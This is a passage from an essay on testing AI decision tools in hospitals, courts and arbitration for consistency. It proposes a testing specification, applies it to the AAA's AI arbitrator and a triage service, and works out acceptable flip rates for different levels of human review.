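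*Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the advisers postponed action in May 2026 while they studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organised a symposium. In June, the committee above them sent the rule back for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

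### A specification for deployment

Hospitals, courts and arbitration bodies therefore have to write most of their own standard. The experiments on language models support seven requirements.

| Requirement | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The outcome should not depend on when someone runs the file | Rerun unchanged files and count changed decisions |
| Invariance to listed non-material facts | Like cases deserve like decisions | Change one listed detail at a time and subtract the run-to-run baseline |
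| Response to material facts | Ignoring a relevant fact treats different cases alike | Add the fact to cases in which it should reverse the decision |
| Testing in the real deployment context | A model's preferences can shift with the surrounding task | Run the test files through the finished tool |
| Retesting after updates | An update can change decisions while average accuracy stays level | Compare the old and new versions on a private set of cases |
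| Records that allow a rerun | Nobody can properly investigate a decision they cannot reproduce | Pick past decisions at random and try to reproduce them |
| A route to review | Some errors occur in every run, and some facts never reach the file | Submit files with known errors and count how many reviewers correct in time |

The list of non-material facts, which should not affect the decision, is the part of a consistency test most open to dispute. Clinicians or lawyers should agree on it before testing, because a hospital that writes the list afterwards could leave out a detail that had changed the model's decisions. They also need a separate list for each type of decision. A patient's address should not affect whether she is diagnosed with pneumonia, but it may determine whether a nurse can visit her at home.

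The Omnibus lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but only where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Testing whether ethnicity alters the tool's advice should rarely require real patients' data, because the test can use invented files that differ only in ethnicity. Real data might be necessary to check whether the tool has treated actual patients of different ethnicities differently.

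A hospital or court should test the whole tool, since variation can enter before the model starts its analysis. Suppose a perfectly stable model relies on a search tool that returns a different precedent in 5% of runs. The final answer could then vary in up to 5% of runs, and a test of the model alone would not detect this variation. In its guidance on courts, the Commission similarly assesses a tool for repetitive cases as a whole, because the parts together can influence a judgment even if one of them alone would be exempt.

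A hospital can test a finished tool by running it on live files without showing anyone its advice. The Omnibus lets providers of AI medical devices run real-world tests like this outside regulators' supervised schemes, subject to safeguards.

The hospital can retest the tool only if it knows that something has changed. Its contract should require the provider to give notice before changing the model, the system prompt or the documents the tool searches. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That template would be a good place to include a flip rate.

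To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the exact text the model received, including any retrieved documents, along with the model version, the settings and the original answer. An exact match may also require the same hardware and software, which customers of a commercial service seldom control. The auditor can then run the same input 20 times to see whether the original decision was typical. If only 2 of the 20 runs produce that decision, someone should reconsider the case, even if the original answer was well argued.

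A request for review has to reach someone who can change the decision while it still matters. A six-week complaints procedure may be adequate for a refund, but it is useless to a patient who has been told to stay at home with an asthma attack.

### The AI arbitrator and two other uses

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that need no oral hearing, and both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises the claims and lets the parties check the summary. It then evaluates the merits and drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits if necessary and issues.

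Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra drainage work, and the contract requires a signed order before any extra work begins. Whether the subcontractor has that order is a material fact, and the company's name is not. The system should normally favour the subcontractor more when the order is in the file, whichever side's submission comes first.

An award also includes an amount, so checking only who wins would miss some of the variation. For example, the subcontractor could win in all 20 runs but receive anything from $22,000 to $40,000. The AAA would need to set an acceptable margin in advance, such as 5% of the claim.

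Letting the parties check the summary is a good safeguard, because they can restore a fact the system left out. The final review is less reliable, because the human arbitrator sees the result of only one run. The arbitrator could record a provisional view before reading the draft, or see the results of several runs.

This review matters more in arbitration than in court because American courts seldom overturn an award. The Federal Arbitration Act limits the grounds for doing so mainly to serious misconduct, such as fraud or evident bias, and cases where arbitrators exceed their powers. An ordinary mistake of law is not normally enough, so a party that loses by chance usually has no appeal.

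*Clashing Frameworks*, an article on arbitration and the EU AI Act, notes that the Act treats some AI uses in dispute resolution as potentially high-risk when the process has legal effects. Recital 61 of the Act, in a copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires that final decision-making "remain a human-driven activity". The recital discusses judges, but the same principle would be valuable in arbitration. An arbitrator who signed every AI-written draft without reading it would follow the principle only formally.

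The table applies the specification to the AI arbitrator and to two other uses.

| | Legal research aid | Patient triage service | AI arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision | A lawyer who can read the sources | Often the patient alone | A human arbitrator with a draft award |
| Repeatability | If runs disagree, show both answers | Same level of urgency, with the strictest limit on missed emergencies | Same winner, and an amount within a set margin |
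| Non-material facts | The client's name | Spelling, a friend's bare opinion | Company names, order of submissions |
| Material facts | Jurisdiction, a later ruling | Breathlessness, being unable to keep water down | A signed order, a missed deadline |
| Deployment context | The firm's own database and instructions | Whole conversations, with follow-up questions | Complete case files and corrected summaries |
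| Updates | Retest regularly | Retest before every release | Retest before release, and keep one version throughout a case |
| Records | Question, sources and model version | The whole conversation and model version | The full file, at least until the time for a challenge has passed |
| Review | The lawyer checks the sources and the opposing argument | A nurse is available immediately | The arbitrator forms a view before reading the draft |

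More variation between runs is acceptable in a legal research aid, as long as the user sees the different results. If five runs find different but relevant precedents, a lawyer may benefit from having all of them. A patient who receives five different levels of urgency has no similar way to choose among them.

### How the limit tightens as human review weakens

Suppose a triage service makes 100,000 decisions a year and has a 2% flip rate between two ordinary ways of describing the same complaint:

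100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 people

The advice these 2,000 people receive depends on how they word their messages. If only one of the two recommendations is right and each wording is equally common, about 1,000 of them receive the wrong one. Some flips will be between two acceptable levels of urgency, so far fewer should come to harm. But the same 2% rate in a clinic with 500 patients would affect only ten people, and staff might know all of them.

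Human review reduces the number of people affected:

people affected = decisions × flip rate × (1 − share of flips that reviewers put right)

Suppose the service decides that no more than 100 people a year should be left in this position. The table shows the highest flip rate that meets this limit, and how many independent test cases, all without flips, the service would need to show with 95% confidence that its flip rate is below that maximum.

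| Share of flips that reviewers put right | Highest acceptable flip rate | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 299 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| None | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The limit of 100 is only an example, and a service should set a much lower one for flips between sending an ambulance and advising rest at home. Removing an effective reviewer makes the acceptable flip rate ten times lower and the necessary test about ten times larger. An organisation that plans to save money by cutting review should budget for the extra testing.

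It should also measure the share in the first column before relying on it. Reviewers who defer to the model, as doctors seem to have done in the trial by Qazi and others, may correct far fewer than half the flips. Reviewers may do even worse on close legal questions, where the wrong answer can be as well argued as the right one. A triage service could estimate its share by giving nurses a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and counting how many of the incorrect ones they change.

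### Human performance or something stricter

Many people would accept a model that is at least as consistent as the professionals it assists or replaces. The difficulty is that this standard changes greatly with the comparison. Over 100,000 decisions, pathologists' rate of disagreement with their own earlier scores would produce about 4,000 to 9,000 disagreements. The rate for two physicians on a typical ValuePrism dilemma would produce about 42,000. (The tasks also differ in difficulty, which accounts for some of the gap.)

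The best argument for a human standard is that patients and litigants have to choose between real alternatives, including judges as divided as those in the Second Circuit study. If a model is as accurate as the available doctors and varies less than they do, rejecting it as imperfect leaves patients with less consistent care. When no clinician is available at night, the alternative may be a web search. A very strict standard would also favour large companies, because a small court or clinic may be unable to prepare 3,000 test cases.

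The opposing argument is that neither profession accepts its own inconsistency, as Judge Shull's removal showed in law, and that inconsistency is much easier to find and reduce in a model. A hospital can have a model decide the same case 20 times in minutes, with no memory of its earlier decisions, which is impossible with a judge. An organisation that leaves avoidable variation in place therefore has less excuse than a tired doctor. A fault in a widely used model also affects far more people than one doctor's habits do, and a model cannot take responsibility for the result.

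The AI Act's reference to the state of the art suggests that a system should also be compared with other AI systems. When models judged other models' answers, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more stable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If there were a similar gap in triage, a provider that chose the less stable model would need a good reason, such as much better accuracy. This standard would rise as models improved, but it would offer little protection against a fault that all the leading models shared.

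Operators should probably apply different standards to different faults. A tool should be at least as accurate as the people it replaces, and respond at least as well to material facts, when both are measured on the same files. It should be more consistent than those people when a file is rerun or a name is changed, because this variation helps nobody and an operator can easily measure it. For a balanced legal question or a decision like Ruth's, forcing one answer would only hide the disagreement, so the tool should show that the case is close and leave the decision to someone who can explain it to the person affected.

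A looser consistency requirement may be justified for a service whose users would otherwise have no care. A 2% flip rate between advising someone to see a doctor today and advising them to see one tomorrow could be acceptable there, as long as users know that the advice can vary. The same rate would not be acceptable between advising someone to go to an emergency department and advising them to stay at home.
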